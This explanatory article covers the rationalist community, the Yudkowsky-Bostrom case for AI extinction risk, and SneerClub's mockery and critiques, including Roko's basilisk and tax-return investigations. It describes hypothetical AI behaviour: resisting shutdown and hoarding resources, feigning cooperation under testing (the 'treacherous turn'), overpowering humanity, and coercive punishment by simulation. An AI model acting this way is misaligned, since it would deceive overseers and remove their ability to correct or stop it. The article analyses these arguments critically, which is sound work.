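# SneerClub and left-wing criticism of rationalist arguments about AI risk

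## Rationalists, LessWrong and the claim that AI could kill everyone

The rationalists are a loose community of bloggers, programmers and researchers who share an interest in reasoning well. They are unrelated to the philosophical school of Descartes. Many of them believe that advanced artificial intelligence could kill everyone. The community formed in the late 2000s around the essays of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer, and LessWrong, the website he founded. Prominent computer scientists, staff at AI companies and a few politicians have since come to share its worry about AI. Critics, many of them on the left, have responded with both ridicule and argument. They say the worry distracts from the damage AI already does, serves the companies building AI, and rests on a suspect ideology.

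### The community

In November 2006 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson started Overcoming Bias, a group blog about errors in reasoning. Yudkowsky moved his posts to LessWrong early in 2009, according to a history of the site on the EA Forum, and they became its founding texts, the Sequences. They teach readers to watch for cognitive biases (systematic errors of judgement) and to hold beliefs as probabilities that they revise as new evidence arrives. People with this habit will even estimate the probability that the world will end.

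In 2010 Yudkowsky began publishing a long Harry Potter fan fiction, and in a 2013 survey of 1,636 LessWrong readers, a quarter said they had found the site through it. Around the same time Scott Alexander, one of the site's most popular writers, moved to his own blog, Slate Star Codex. Activity on LessWrong declined until a full-time team relaunched it in late 2017.

AI was part of LessWrong from the start. Yudkowsky had already helped create the nonprofit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in Berkeley, California, and he hoped that some of the site's readers would donate to it. In the site's most notorious episode, in July 2010, a user named Roko suggested that a future superintelligence might torture simulations of people who had heard of the idea and failed to help build it. Yudkowsky removed the post and banned the subject for five years, and the ban made the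 idea famous as "Roko's basilisk". LessWrong's own page of criticisms lists the basilisk alongside charges that the community is a cult and that it is close to neoreaction, a far-right, anti-democratic movement.

Yudkowsky and Alexander have both rejected neoreaction, and surveys do not show a right-wing readership. In a 2016 survey, 28 of 3,060 LessWrong users called themselves neoreactionary. Han, in *Rat Traps*, cites a 2024 survey of readers of Alexander's current blog, Astral Codex Ten, in which about 20 percent identified as libertarian, 35 percent as liberal and 30 percent as social democratic. Han, a long-time reader who grew tired of the genre, still finds the community hard to endorse as a whole because some self-described members engage seriously with "insidious ideas". The surveys cover only how readers describe themselves, so they are weak evidence of what the leading writers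 and donors believe.

The community overlaps heavily with effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to do the most good per unit of money or effort. Effective altruists give to global health, animal welfare and the prevention of catastrophes. In a 2014 survey of effective altruists, 31 percent had first heard of the movement through LessWrong. By 2020 the share had fallen to 8.2 percent. About one in five LessWrong users called themselves effective altruists in 2016.

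Both circles have ties to the AI companies, above all Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. Han writes that an attentive reader of the rationalist blogs could almost watch the group that became Anthropic take shape. All seven of Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* The same article reports that nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an EA conference in San Francisco in early 2026, more than twice the number from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab combined. But two of the founders, Dario and Daniela Amodei, have distanced themselves from the movement. Transformer has its own tie to EA, as its main funder is Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker in the EA tradition formerly called Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith (2025), in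 *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, describes moving from that grantmaker to Anthropic to help design Claude's character. Duncan (2026), in *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, attributes much of the recent public worry to the resignation of one Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, on September 8, 2026.

### The argument, premise by premise

Two books carry the case. One is Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), by Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who then directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. The other is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI. Their subject is superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental work. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people, is a stage on the way. The argument runs like this:

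1. AI can come to exceed people.
2. Capability does not bring good goals.
3. Almost any goal gives an AI reasons to gain resources and avoid shutdown.
4. Nobody yet knows how to make such a system pursue the goals its makers intend.

MIRI's *The Problem* argues from hardware and precedent that AI can exceed people. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and adding computing power to a machine is easier than growing a larger brain. AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go, went from no knowledge of the game to beating any human in three days, without studying human play. An AI that can do AI research could also speed up the development of its successors. Yudkowsky and Soares set no date. Kraus (2025) explains in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of their book, that they think superintelligence will arrive at some point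 because companies are trying to build it and stand to profit from it, and because no law of physics rules it out. Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, and most human work has neither, so AlphaGo Zero is only partial evidence that AI can exceed people.

The claim about goals is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Bostrom (2012) named this the orthogonality thesis in *The Superintelligent Will*. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, so a highly intelligent machine could have calculating digits of pi as its only goal. Bostrom argues that the thesis could hold even if moral truths exist and move anyone who fully grasps them, because a machine could plan superbly and still lack whatever it takes to grasp them. In *Orthogonality*, a page of their book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that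 understands ethics well enough to ace an exam but still chooses each action by how many tiny titanium cubes it yields. The thesis concerns which minds are possible, and Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Soares all say that it leaves open how hard any particular one is to build.

Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is the reason to doubt that a machine with a strange goal would keep to itself, which might make it harmless. It holds that an agent is more likely to achieve nearly any goal if it stays in operation, keeps the goal unchanged, becomes more intelligent, and has better technology and more matter and energy. For example, an agent whose only aim is to make 32 paperclips can, once it has made them, use further resources to check the count repeatedly. It has no reason to stop if it gives up nothing by using those resources.

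Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar point with chess. A good chess program defends its queen because doing so helps it win, and nobody has to program it to value queens for their own sake. *Resources for Chapter 3* explains that they use "wanting" to mean steering reliably toward an outcome and adapting to obstacles, whether or not the AI feels anything. A person about to switch off such an AI would be an obstacle. Bostrom writes that limitless acquisition makes sense for an agent with cheap technology and no serious rivals, but that an agent among others of similar power may not find it worthwhile.

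None of this would matter much if engineers could simply choose an AI's goal. Alignment is the work of making an AI system reliably do what its makers or users intend, and it is where Yudkowsky and Soares are most pessimistic. Engineers train a modern AI system rather than writing it line by line. They start with billions of random numbers, called weights, and an automatic procedure repeatedly adjusts all of them to produce better answers. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) likens this to giving a plant water, soil and sunlight without knowing much about its DNA. The resulting system works, but nobody can tell what its goals are by looking at the weights.

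The book uses an analogy with evolution to suggest what goals such a process would produce. Natural selection favored ancestors whose taste for sugar led them to energy-rich food. Their descendants later invented sucralose, which satisfies the taste but supplies no energy. Similarly, an AI that learns to earn its testers' approval might acquire some inner preference that matches the testers' wishes during training but departs from them once the AI has more freedom. Kraus finds the comparison shaky because evolution had no engineer who could pause it, check its progress and change the tests.

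Testing, though, may not reveal an AI's bad goals, because of what Bostrom calls the treacherous turn. A weak AI with bad goals has good reason to cooperate, since its makers would otherwise correct it or shut it down. It acts on its own goals only when they can no longer stop it. A safe AI and a dangerous one that is waiting to act could therefore both pass the tests. MIRI concludes that the first real test of an alignment method comes when failure would be fatal. The same reasoning makes the theory hard to refute by experience, which some opponents count against it. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) titled their reply to the book *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*.

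A hostile superintelligence would still have to defeat humanity. Bostrom's case includes what the blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2014) calls the first mover thesis, that the first superintelligence could gain a decisive advantage by being first. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the contest to an 1825 cavalry regiment facing a modern army. Kraus is not persuaded, because weaker AI systems could watch the stronger ones for signs of plotting, laboratories could tighten their security, and billions of other capable AI agents might already exist by then and stand in the way. He also sees no clear reason to expect a sharp break between the last AI that people can safely study and the first that could overpower them. Without that break, each generation of systems could help make the next one safe. The claim that a superintelligence would win looks like the weakest part of the argument, because it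 depends on how suddenly abilities arrive, which none of the four premises establishes.

Proponents of the claim also differ over how strong the conclusion is. Bostrom considers existential catastrophe a "plausible default outcome", in the wording of an argument map titled *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*. Yudkowsky and Soares write that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". Soares was slightly more cautious in an interview with Persuasion, where he called this the most likely outcome. Proponents disagree about tactics too. A review of their book on Astral Codex Ten contrasts MIRI, which wants to make the case without compromise, with "incrementalists" who prefer a moderate message that preserves access to industry and government.

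### What a small chance amounts to

Rationalists and AI researchers use the term p(doom) for a person's own estimate of the probability that AI causes extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The published figures are estimates of different things, so they are hard to compare. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited scientists in the field, has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within 20 years at 10 percent; on another occasion he put the "existential threat" at more than 50 percent. Jan Leike, who led a safety team at OpenAI, gave a range of 10 to 90 percent. MIRI's leaders give a figure above 90 percent, assuming governments do not intervene forcefully and soon. All of these figures are judgements, and there are no past cases to check them against.

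Much of the argument's grip comes from what happens when the estimate is low. Suppose the chance that AI kills everyone is 1 percent, and round the world's population to 8 billion:

0.01 × 8,000,000,000 = 80,000,000

A 1 percent chance of killing all 8 billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, roughly the population of Germany. This is an average over a 99 percent chance that nobody dies of this cause and a 1 percent chance that everybody does. Someone who accepts the 1 percent estimate and weighs risks this way has to treat AI as one of the largest dangers there is, but the calculation doesn't show that the estimate is right.

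The figure is larger under longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority because so many people may live in it. If humanity would otherwise last another million years, with 100 million births a year, somewhat fewer than now, there would be 100 trillion future people. A 1 percent chance of extinction now would then mean an expected loss of a trillion future lives on top of the 80 million. Lowering the risk by a thousandth of a percentage point saves 80,000 expected lives if only living people count, and a billion if future people count as well. By the second count, almost no charity that helps people alive today saves as many expected lives, and many critics find this the most alarming thing about longtermism. Philosophers disagree about whether to count future people this way. Some hold that extinction is no worse than the deaths it involves, and others that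 the loss of everyone who would have come later makes it worse.

Someone who thinks the danger is large and near can ignore the dispute over longtermism. Hinton's estimate of a 10 percent chance over 20 years implies 800 million expected deaths among people now alive, or 40 million a year, compared with about 60 million deaths a year now from all causes. Yudkowsky once told Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, that Roose had a 99.5 percent chance of being killed by AI. Neither figure counts unborn people, so even a completely successful attack on longtermism would not answer this version of the fear, which depends on whether the probability is roughly right. The wider term "existential risk" covers both extinction and the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects, and a count of deaths is a poor measure of the second.

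### Present harms and the critics

Present harms are the damage AI does now, such as biased decisions, surveillance, job loss, exploited labour, copied work and the burden of data centers. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, for theft after face recognition software wrongly matched him to a shoplifter on video. Time magazine reported in January 2023 that workers in Kenya had earned less than two dollars an hour labelling descriptions of violence and sexual abuse so that OpenAI could filter such material out of ChatGPT. Kraus mentions a harm specific to chatbots, which sometimes encourage delusions or suicidal thoughts in users. Many critics put these cases first because they have identifiable victims and don't depend on estimates of probability.

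The critics include SneerClub, an online forum that dates from the mid-2010s and mostly makes fun of rationalist writing. Others are AI ethics scholars, who study harms like the one Williams suffered. One of them, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, coined the acronym TESCREAL with the philosopher Émile Torres for seven ideologies that they say drive the pursuit of AGI. *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, a review in Truthdig, makes a related argument that Yudkowsky and Soares's concern for safety is cover for transhumanism, the project of remaking human beings through technology. Socialist writers see the danger in the companies that own AI and decide what to use it for.

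Others on the left share the fear, or at least take it seriously. In March 2026 Bernie Sanders, the American senator and democratic socialist, posted a video in which he asks AI experts, including Yudkowsky, whether humanity is in danger. Gyges (2026) reproduces the post in *AI Safety Is Mostly A Sex Cult In Berkeley, California*, an attack on Yudkowsky and his circle, who Gyges thinks should not make policy.

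These camps can overlap, since one person might study biased software for a living, vote socialist and post jokes on SneerClub. Many people who reject the argument would not call themselves left-wing. *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, published in the libertarian magazine Reason, dismisses the 2025 book as a "daisy chain of thought experiments". Barnett and colleagues published their reply on the website of Mechanize, an AI company, and begin it by saying that their critics accuse them of work that will destroy the world.

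## SneerClub: what it is and what it says about AI risk

SneerClub started as a subreddit, one of Reddit's user-run forums. In 2023 it moved to awful.systems, an independent site, though a version remains on Reddit. Members post "sneers", which make fun of rationalist texts or people. Many sneers are only jokes, but some members dispute AI risk arguments at length, and a few search court filings and tax returns.

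### A spin-off of r/badphilosophy

SneerClub was founded on August 28, 2015. Issa Rice's *Timeline of the rationality community* takes this date from Reddit's page for the subreddit. LessWrong Wiki's *Sneer Club* gives 2016, but it also quotes a forum slogan boasting of producing hatred of LessWrong "since 2015".

The founders seem to have come from r/badphilosophy, a subreddit for laughing at bad philosophy. Members recall that Yudkowsky and LessWrong came up so often there, and in similar forums about other subjects, that they needed a separate forum. The founders took the name from Yudkowsky, who had described "sneer clubs" as places where bullies gather to pick on chosen targets.

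Early members had different grievances. Some had enjoyed Scott Alexander's Slate Star Codex until they noticed how readily people there accepted the claim that some races are more intelligent than others. Others knew a subject professionally and disliked how rationalists treated it. One computer scientist complained that Yudkowsky had butchered the field.

Marxists are more common on the forum than in the general population. One Marxist member thought this was because rationalists are more hostile to Marxism than to other ideologies, so Marxists who argue online tend to have a bad experience with them and then look for others who have had one too. The same member said that Marxists were hardly the majority, and another member thought that opposition to Nazis was the only belief everyone shared. The forum leans left but has no political program, and many of its members' complaints about rationalists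 have nothing to do with AI.

The new site runs on Lemmy, free software for independently hosted forums. It opened around the time of Reddit's 2023 dispute with its volunteer moderators, which began when the company restricted the outside apps that many of them used. The EFF, a digital rights group, reported that thousands of moderators went on strike, and Slashdot's *Reddit Users Heckle Search for New Mods* reported that some left for Lemmy. SneerClub probably moved for the same reason, but the evidence, its timing and choice of software, is circumstantial. The new site also keeps an archive of the old Reddit threads. The forum is small, with 1,247 listed readers in April 2026, up from 1,166 the previous summer.

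### Why members mock instead of debating

The sidebar at awful.systems invites members to throw dung at the "TREACLES", a play on TESCREAL, and especially at anyone close to LessWrong. Posts about the AI industry are welcome if they have enough to do with AI doom. Members may not debate unless the debate is amusing. Moderators ban advocates of race science (the attempt to prove that some races are innately inferior) and delete their posts. Until then, members are told not to argue with them.

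Members give several reasons for preferring mockery to debate. The simplest is that they find many rationalist claims foolish and see no point in arguing with people who ought to know better. They also come to have fun. When a newcomer suggested a clearer sidebar to attract more people, a member asked whether he was trying to "grow the movement".

One early member liked the rationalists' stated goals, and even their habit of thinking in degrees of confidence, but objected to a pattern in the essays on Slate Star Codex. An essay would treat some claim as obvious, then reason carefully and at length from it to a reactionary conclusion. The logic was usually sound, and the mistake was in the opening claim, which might be false or true only in a narrow sense. A critic who answered the essay step by step would already have accepted that claim.

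Debate also takes time, and someone who laughs and walks away rejects the idea that they have to take part. One member passed on the journalist Max Read's observation that rationalists train themselves to believe they can't simply dismiss a pitch, but must hear all of it and then either write a reply of at least 5,000 words or give in.

Mockery doesn't show an outsider which claim is false or why. People can make the same joke whether or not they have a good answer. One visitor complained of finding only anecdotes and personal insults on the forum. Members replied with links to detailed threads on quantum physics, on literature and architecture, and on how to cook asparagus.

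### The case against AI risk

One of the forum's fuller arguments about AI comes from a thread of early 2022, some months before ChatGPT. A visitor who was thinking of a career in AI safety asked why members regarded work on existential risk as charlatanry. A member answered at length, and the answer amounts to this:

1. Nobody knows how intelligence works. It may be a set of trade-offs instead of a single quantity that engineers can keep raising.
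2. A much smarter AI might still lose to human numbers and logistics. Even with access to the internet, it might not be able to get the workers and materials it needed.
3. Its motives might be too complex for it to want to turn the world into paperclips, and it might not be able to improve itself again and again.
4. Nobody can measure the probability of catastrophe, so rationalists plug in numbers that feel right.
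5. Many rationalists are utilitarians, who judge actions by the total good they do. They multiply the invented number by enormous stakes, so that number can justify almost any use of money and effort.
6. People should therefore work on problems that they know exist, such as the mass extinction of species.

The member credited the point about trade-offs to Maciej Cegłowski, a programmer who runs the bookmarking site Pinboard. He made it in his 2016 talk *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People*, which has been a standard text for sceptics since. Cegłowski observes that people can define intelligence only by pointing to themselves, so they can't know whether a machine could maximize it. He suggests that any mind much smarter than a human one might be crippled by despair, or might spend all its time in contemplation.

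Cegłowski also doubts that intelligence brings power. He points out that Stephen Hawking, though brilliant, could not have made an unwilling cat get into its carrier, and that when Australian soldiers with machine guns set out to cull emus in 1932, the birds scattered and largely escaped. He questions whether an AI could keep improving itself, comparing it to a brain surgeon, who can't find the part of her own brain that is good at surgery, operate on it, and repeat the process until she is the best surgeon in the world. He adds that much of what people call intelligence belongs to whole societies, so a genius alone on an island would not get far.

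The animal examples are entertaining, but they support his argument less than he wants. A cat can refuse to enter a carrier, but people decide where most cats live and whether they breed. The emus survived partly because the army gave up, and people have driven many other species to extinction without trying. The surgeon is a better example, but it depends on brains being hard to experiment on, which may not be true of software. Programmers can copy a program, change the copy, test it and delete it if it is worse.

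Cegłowski also gave a reason for not arguing at all. He distinguished the arguments for a belief from the outside view, which considers what sort of people hold the belief and what it does to them. If members of a cult come to the door with a well-prepared case, a sensible person can turn them away without refuting it. SneerClub's own practice is close to this. It's a reasonable rule for someone with limited time, but people following it would also have dismissed some unpopular beliefs that were true.

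The forum member's first three points contain five separate doubts: about trade-offs, human numbers, access to materials, motives and self-improvement. Suppose that each has an even chance of being correct, independently of the others, and that any one of them would be enough to prevent catastrophe. The chance that all five are mistaken is then

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 0.03

A 3 percent chance of killing 8 billion people is about 250 million expected deaths. The member offered each doubt only as a possibility, but the danger would be negligible only if at least some of the doubts were much more likely than not to be correct.

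The obvious reply is that these even odds are invented too, which is the member's fourth and strongest point. Lowering the probability from 1 percent to one in a billion reduces the expected deaths from 80 million to 8. Most people would call both chances small, and no record of past cases supports one over the other, but the first would justify a vast effort and the second almost none. Anyone who ranks causes by this kind of multiplication is relying on a guess. Another member parodied the practice by claiming that SneerClub saves eight lives per post.

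The objection also counts against the member's own conclusion. If nobody can estimate the probability, nobody can say that it's too low to matter, so the case for putting known problems first needs another basis. That basis might be that people know how to make progress on those problems, and the member did say that it is often unclear what a defense against existential risk would require. But the member also said that rationalists had "as little (or even less) evidence" for their view, which concedes that the member had little evidence too.

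In the same answer, the member objected to a proposal by Nick Bostrom under which everyone would wear cameras and microphones so that the police could stop anyone building a catastrophic weapon, because a government with such powers could become a tyranny that nobody could organize against. When the visitor asked whether Bostrom wanted this, the member conceded that Bostrom didn't seem to find it desirable in itself and treated it as the least bad option. Bostrom was writing about technologies so destructive that they ruin any civilization that discovers them by default, and he presented mass surveillance as one of the few things that might help. The member's worry still stands, because a measure meant to prevent one permanent disaster could cause another.

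Several people in the thread defended some concern about AI. One granted that the doubts were reasonable but thought they missed the point. This person argued that nobody knew whether intelligence is a trade-off or what an AI's motives would be because hardly anyone was studying these questions, and that this was a reason to pay experts to find out. The visitor wasn't sure that superintelligence was technically feasible but still thought the risk deserved some research, though less than it was getting compared with pandemics, nuclear policy or inequality. These replies are stronger than their reception in the thread suggests, because ignorance about a problem is quite a good reason to spend a little on research, even if it doesn't justify spending a fortune.

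A third participant, a SneerClub regular, agreed with Yudkowsky that aligning AGI would be hard. The member compared it to giving every nation fair access to a space elevator, when nobody could build one and nobody was trying. The comparison was weak even then, because OpenAI and DeepMind were openly trying to build AGI, and it is weaker now that AI systems are far more capable.

Some members' main complaint was about priorities. One admitted to sometimes shuddering at the thought of the Yellowstone supervolcano, and didn't mind other people worrying about AI. But this member was infuriated to hear AI called the big issue by people who thought a bit of economic growth would take care of climate change and inequality. By the end of the exchange, the visitor had decided it was easier to do good in a field with more immediate problems, and was looking at using data science in global health or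 animal welfare. This is only one anonymous case, but it shows that argument on the forum can sometimes change a person's plans.

### Roko's basilisk

Critics often cite Roko's basilisk, which Yudkowsky banned from LessWrong, as an example of where rationalist reasoning can lead. Roko's post, "Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick", begins with a benevolent superintelligence. Every day without such an AI, people die whom it could have saved, so it would prefer to have existed sooner. Anyone who knew this in advance could have helped it exist sooner by donating money.

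The AI can't reach back in time to make them give. But Yudkowsky had been working on a decision theory in which two parties who can predict each other may strike a kind of bargain without being in contact. If someone today predicts that the AI will punish everyone who knew about it and failed to help, that person has a reason to donate now. The AI would understand that people donate because they expect punishment, which gives it a reason to be the kind of AI that punishes.

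Many of the people concerned would be dead by then, so the AI would create and torture simulations of them. This is frightening only to someone who thinks, as some rationalists do, that an exact copy of a person's mind is that person. In April 2026 a SneerClub member mocked an essay Scott Alexander published on April 1, 2018, in which an AI makes a million copies of someone, so that nearly all of that person is inside the simulation. The member pointed out that Roko's threat needs the same assumption.

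In the argument's final step, the AI can't influence people who have never thought about its threat, because they can't predict the punishment. Reading the argument is therefore what puts a reader in danger, so it is named after the basilisk, a legendary monster that was supposed to kill anyone who looked at it. The LessWrong Wiki calls the argument a "memetic hazard", an idea that harms the people who learn it, and notes that the hazard required beliefs found almost nowhere outside LessWrong.

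The weak step is the claim that the AI would punish people. Once the AI exists, torturing simulations cannot change when it was built and would waste computing power. A threat made in advance works only on people who give in to such threats, and the AI has no reason to carry one out against someone who resolves to ignore them. One can just as easily imagine an AI that punishes the people who did help.

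Yudkowsky did not endorse the argument. He later said he had been angry with Roko for publishing something Roko himself believed could hurt readers. But he had written part of his reply in capital letters, and to outsiders the reply and the ban looked like panic.

RationalWiki, a website that debunks pseudoscience and cranks, did the most to keep the story in circulation. Its editors had created a page about LessWrong in May 2010, two months before Roko's post. They later published a long explanation of the basilisk, a copy of the deleted text and some reassurance for frightened readers. While LessWrong would not discuss the subject, curious people learned about it from critics. David Gerard, one of RationalWiki's best-known editors, also posts on SneerClub. In *Reliable Sources*, TracingWoodgrains accuses him of shaping the rationalists' public image from behind the scenes.

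The critic Elizabeth Sandifer expanded on the idea in her book *Neoreaction a Basilisk* (2017). She reads Yudkowsky alongside two neoreactionary writers, Curtis Yarvin and Nick Land, and treats the basilisk as a horror story about a man who builds a system of pure reason and then has to flee its conclusions. She argues that each of the three arrives at some consequence of his own thinking that he can't face. It's a clever reading, though it groups Yudkowsky with a movement he rejects.

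The basilisk episode is fair evidence about the community's judgement, because people who taught others to reason calmly about strange ideas handled this one badly. But it is a weak argument against AI risk. The usual case for that risk rests on the worry that nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, and doesn't involve simulations or bargains with a future machine.

### Tax returns and gossip

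Some posts on the forum's front page in April 2026 were directly about AI. One member complained that the trailer for a new documentary, *The AI Doc*, made it look like criti-hype, Lee Vinsel's word for criticism that accepts and feeds a technology's hype. Another recommended an attack on popular science videos about AI doom, and was glad that its author kept returning to reports of people who had harmed themselves or others because of chatbots.

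Other posts are about the rationalists' money. In December 2025 CinnasVerses, a pseudonymous member, reviewed the 2024 tax returns of about ten nonprofits. MIRI had spent $6.5 million in 2024 against revenue of $1.5 million, and was drawing on $25 million it had received in 2021. The review was sympathetic in places. CinnasVerses called GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor people, an excellent idea in principle, and judged that the accounting errors its auditor had found were not sinister.

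Posts at the other end of the range offer guesses and gossip. One of the two highest-scoring posts on the page said it was extremely likely that the suspect in an attack on a house was a LessWrong reader, and added that little else seemed to be known about him. Several posts discuss the relationships and sexual tastes of named rationalists. Such details may matter when someone has abused a position of power, but they don't affect whether anyone's argument about AI is correct.

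An April 2026 post about Lighthaven, a conference campus in Berkeley, is a good example of a sneer based on documents. Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that operates LessWrong, runs the campus in a former hotel, the Rose Garden Inn. But the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), an older nonprofit known for its workshops, listed the property on its tax returns for 2022, 2023 and 2024. CinnasVerses quotes the 2024 return as showing about $22 million in land, buildings and equipment and almost $21 million in secured debt, and asks who the lender was.

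A lawsuit revealed who lent the money for the hotel. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, went bankrupt in November 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been a leading donor to effective altruism, and the managers of the bankrupt estate sued CFAR to recover some of the money. In their filing, they named the lender as Slimrock Investments, a company registered in Singapore. The Guardian, reporting on the suit in 2024, identified Slimrock's owner as Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped create Skype and funds work on AI risk. Slimrock lent $16.5 million for the hotel and $3.5 million for renovations. The hotel is security for the loan, so Slimrock can claim it if Lightcone fails to pay.

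CinnasVerses presented most of this as a hypothesis, and it's correct. It was also already public, because someone at Lightcone had written in an EA Forum thread, *Where did/does Lightcone get the money to run?*, that the team owed Tallinn "~$16MM-or-a-hotel". CinnasVerses's post opens by charging that rationalist organizations gave their members and the tax authorities different accounts of the property. The difference may have an ordinary explanation. Until the end of 2024, as CinnasVerses notes elsewhere, Lighthaven and LessWrong operated as projects within CFAR, so it was natural for CFAR to report the property. CFAR also has a mortgage on a smaller house in Bodega Bay, so part of the debt on its return may be unrelated to Lighthaven.

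The post is less reliable about motives. CinnasVerses infers that donors to Lightcone are really paying Slimrock, and that loan payments are the charity's largest expense. By Lightcone's figures, Lighthaven cost $3.6 million to run in 2025, including $1 million paid on the loan, and earned $3.2 million from customers. Donations covered the remaining $400,000. In an earlier budget, Lightcone put salaries at $1.6 million, more than the loan payment.

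CinnasVerses also suggests that Tallinn collects tax deductions for gifts that come back to him as loan payments. The post cites no tax return or statement from Tallinn showing that he has claimed such deductions.

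## How rationalists have answered the ridicule

Yudkowsky explained this kind of mockery before SneerClub existed, in the passage that gave the forum its name. He was trying to account for the dislike of his fan fiction on Dark Lord Potter, a Harry Potter fan forum. In the full text, on LessWrong Wiki, he writes that such a club attracts bullies because its members enjoy landing a blow and the others congratulate them for it.

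He expected such people to score high on what psychologists call the "Dark Triad": narcissism (self-importance), Machiavellianism (willingness to manipulate others) and psychopathy (lack of empathy and remorse). He also thought a club that began with an easy target would go on to harder ones. He guessed that RationalWiki had started by sneering at homeopathy and then moved on to subjects like quantum mechanics.

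Yudkowsky marks most of these steps as guesses, with phrases like "I expect" and "I suspect", and he offers no data. The guess about RationalWiki seems wrong. According to TracingWoodgrains, sceptics founded the site in response to Conservapedia, a conservative Christian's alternative to Wikipedia. The idea that approval encourages sneering is more plausible, but it applies to any forum where readers vote on comments, including LessWrong.

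SneerClub's founders put the passage in their sidebar as a motto. Some LessWrong users have read this as an admission that the members are bullies and proud of it. A SneerClub moderator told them the motto was meant sarcastically.

### An attempt to bridge the gap

That exchange took place during an experiment by a LessWrong user who wanted to bridge the "worldview gap" between the two forums. The user posted on both, asking which basic assumption people most wished the other side shared. The user wanted answers to be free of jargon and painfully earnest, and welcomed stories, diagrams and condescension.

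A moderator soon shut down the discussion on SneerClub, then went to LessWrong and called the people there delusional. One LessWrong user said that the user might as well ask chimpanzees why they throw dung. Another replied that this was a poor way to seem different from SneerClub. A third thought there was no misunderstanding to clear up, because SneerClub understood the rationalist worldview well enough and simply rejected it.

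One participant believed that most sneerers wanted to raise their own status by bullying anyone who looked vulnerable, but responded anyway. This person wrote that if conventional opinion is usually right, rationalists will look unusually stupid, because they ignore existing wisdom and try to work everything out for themselves. But the participant also argued that conventional opinion was embarrassingly wrong in every earlier era, and that it would be a strange coincidence if ours were the first to get everything right.

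This describes the disagreement well but gives little support to the rationalist side. Conventional opinion is surely wrong about something, but that doesn't show it's wrong about AI, and most unconventional ideas have been wrong too.

The user's post disappeared from SneerClub, though its comments remained visible. The plan had depended on earnest answers from users of both forums, and only the discussion on LessWrong was still open.

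### Aaronson's complaint

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who works on quantum computing, is a frequent target of the forum. His main objection is that he learns nothing from it. When he reads Slate Star Codex, he learns some history, or something about a psychiatric drug, even if he rejects the conclusion. Aaronson wrote in *Not the critic who counts* that he had expected to find something similar on SneerClub at least occasionally. He imagined a thread where posters assumed that Yudkowsky and Bostrom were talking nonsense about AI, then asked whether minds far more intelligent than ours are possible and, if they aren't, what principle rules them out.

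He said this never happened. Later, in a long thread in early 2022, a member doubted that intelligence is a single quantity that engineers can keep raising. That thread provided much of what he had asked for. His complaint is fair about the forum's ordinary jokes but too sweeping about the forum as a whole.

In the comments on Aaronson's post, a reader named Eli Schiff defended sneering as a kind of satire. He argued that criticism doesn't have to be constructive or useful to its target, and that one could call the post itself a sneer at Aaronson's critics. Aaronson replied that he didn't object to harsh criticism of ideas, especially when the critic tries to build something better. He added that people who criticize a field seriously often find its members so eager to talk that they end up joining it, with a few unorthodox opinions, as had happened to him with the rationalists.

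If the critics whom rationalists find most worth talking to often end up joining them, that helps explain why the remaining outside critics can look unserious to rationalists. It would also give SneerClub's members a sensible reason to avoid debate, if they don't want to join.

In February 2019 Aaronson reported in *De-sneering my life* that he had stopped reading the forum more than a month earlier. He had been spending hours on it every week and lying awake wondering why two thousand Reddit users hated him. Its own members had begged him to stop. He blamed the habit on a part of his mind, perhaps left over from childhood bullying, that kept looking for proof that society hates people like him.

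### The investigation of David Gerard

TracingWoodgrains, a pseudonymous writer, investigated David Gerard, a RationalWiki editor who also posts on SneerClub and has been a volunteer administrator of Wikipedia since 2004. After searching decades of Gerard's edits and posts and interviewing dozens of people, TracingWoodgrains concluded that Gerard had used Wikipedia to pursue a grudge.

By this account, Gerard once liked LessWrong. He began posting there in October 2010, wrote more than 3,000 comments over a few years, and told RationalWiki's readers that most LessWrong articles were very interesting. But Roko's basilisk bothered him, as did the users who brought up race and IQ. In July 2014 he started editing Wikipedia's article on LessWrong, and he became its most frequent editor. TracingWoodgrains says that he played up the basilisk and a link with neoreaction, and removed favorable material.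 In 2018, for instance, he deleted news of the site's redesign, saying it lacked reliable sources.

One charge is that Gerard helped create a source he later relied on. Wikipedia doesn't let editors publish their own research. Gerard spent six months helping Elizabeth Sandifer research, edit and publicize *Neoreaction a Basilisk*, and the book cites the RationalWiki page on the basilisk that he had largely written. A friend of Sandifer's then wrote an essay about the book, and Gerard cited the essay on Wikipedia as evidence that LessWrong was connected with neoreaction.

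Gerard also edited the Wikipedia article about Scott Alexander. In June 2020 Alexander announced that the New York Times was about to print his real name, which he had kept off his blog, partly for the sake of his psychiatric patients. Gerard sent the reporter a large amount of material. On Wikipedia, he repeatedly restored a reference to an academic paper that Alexander had published under his real name.

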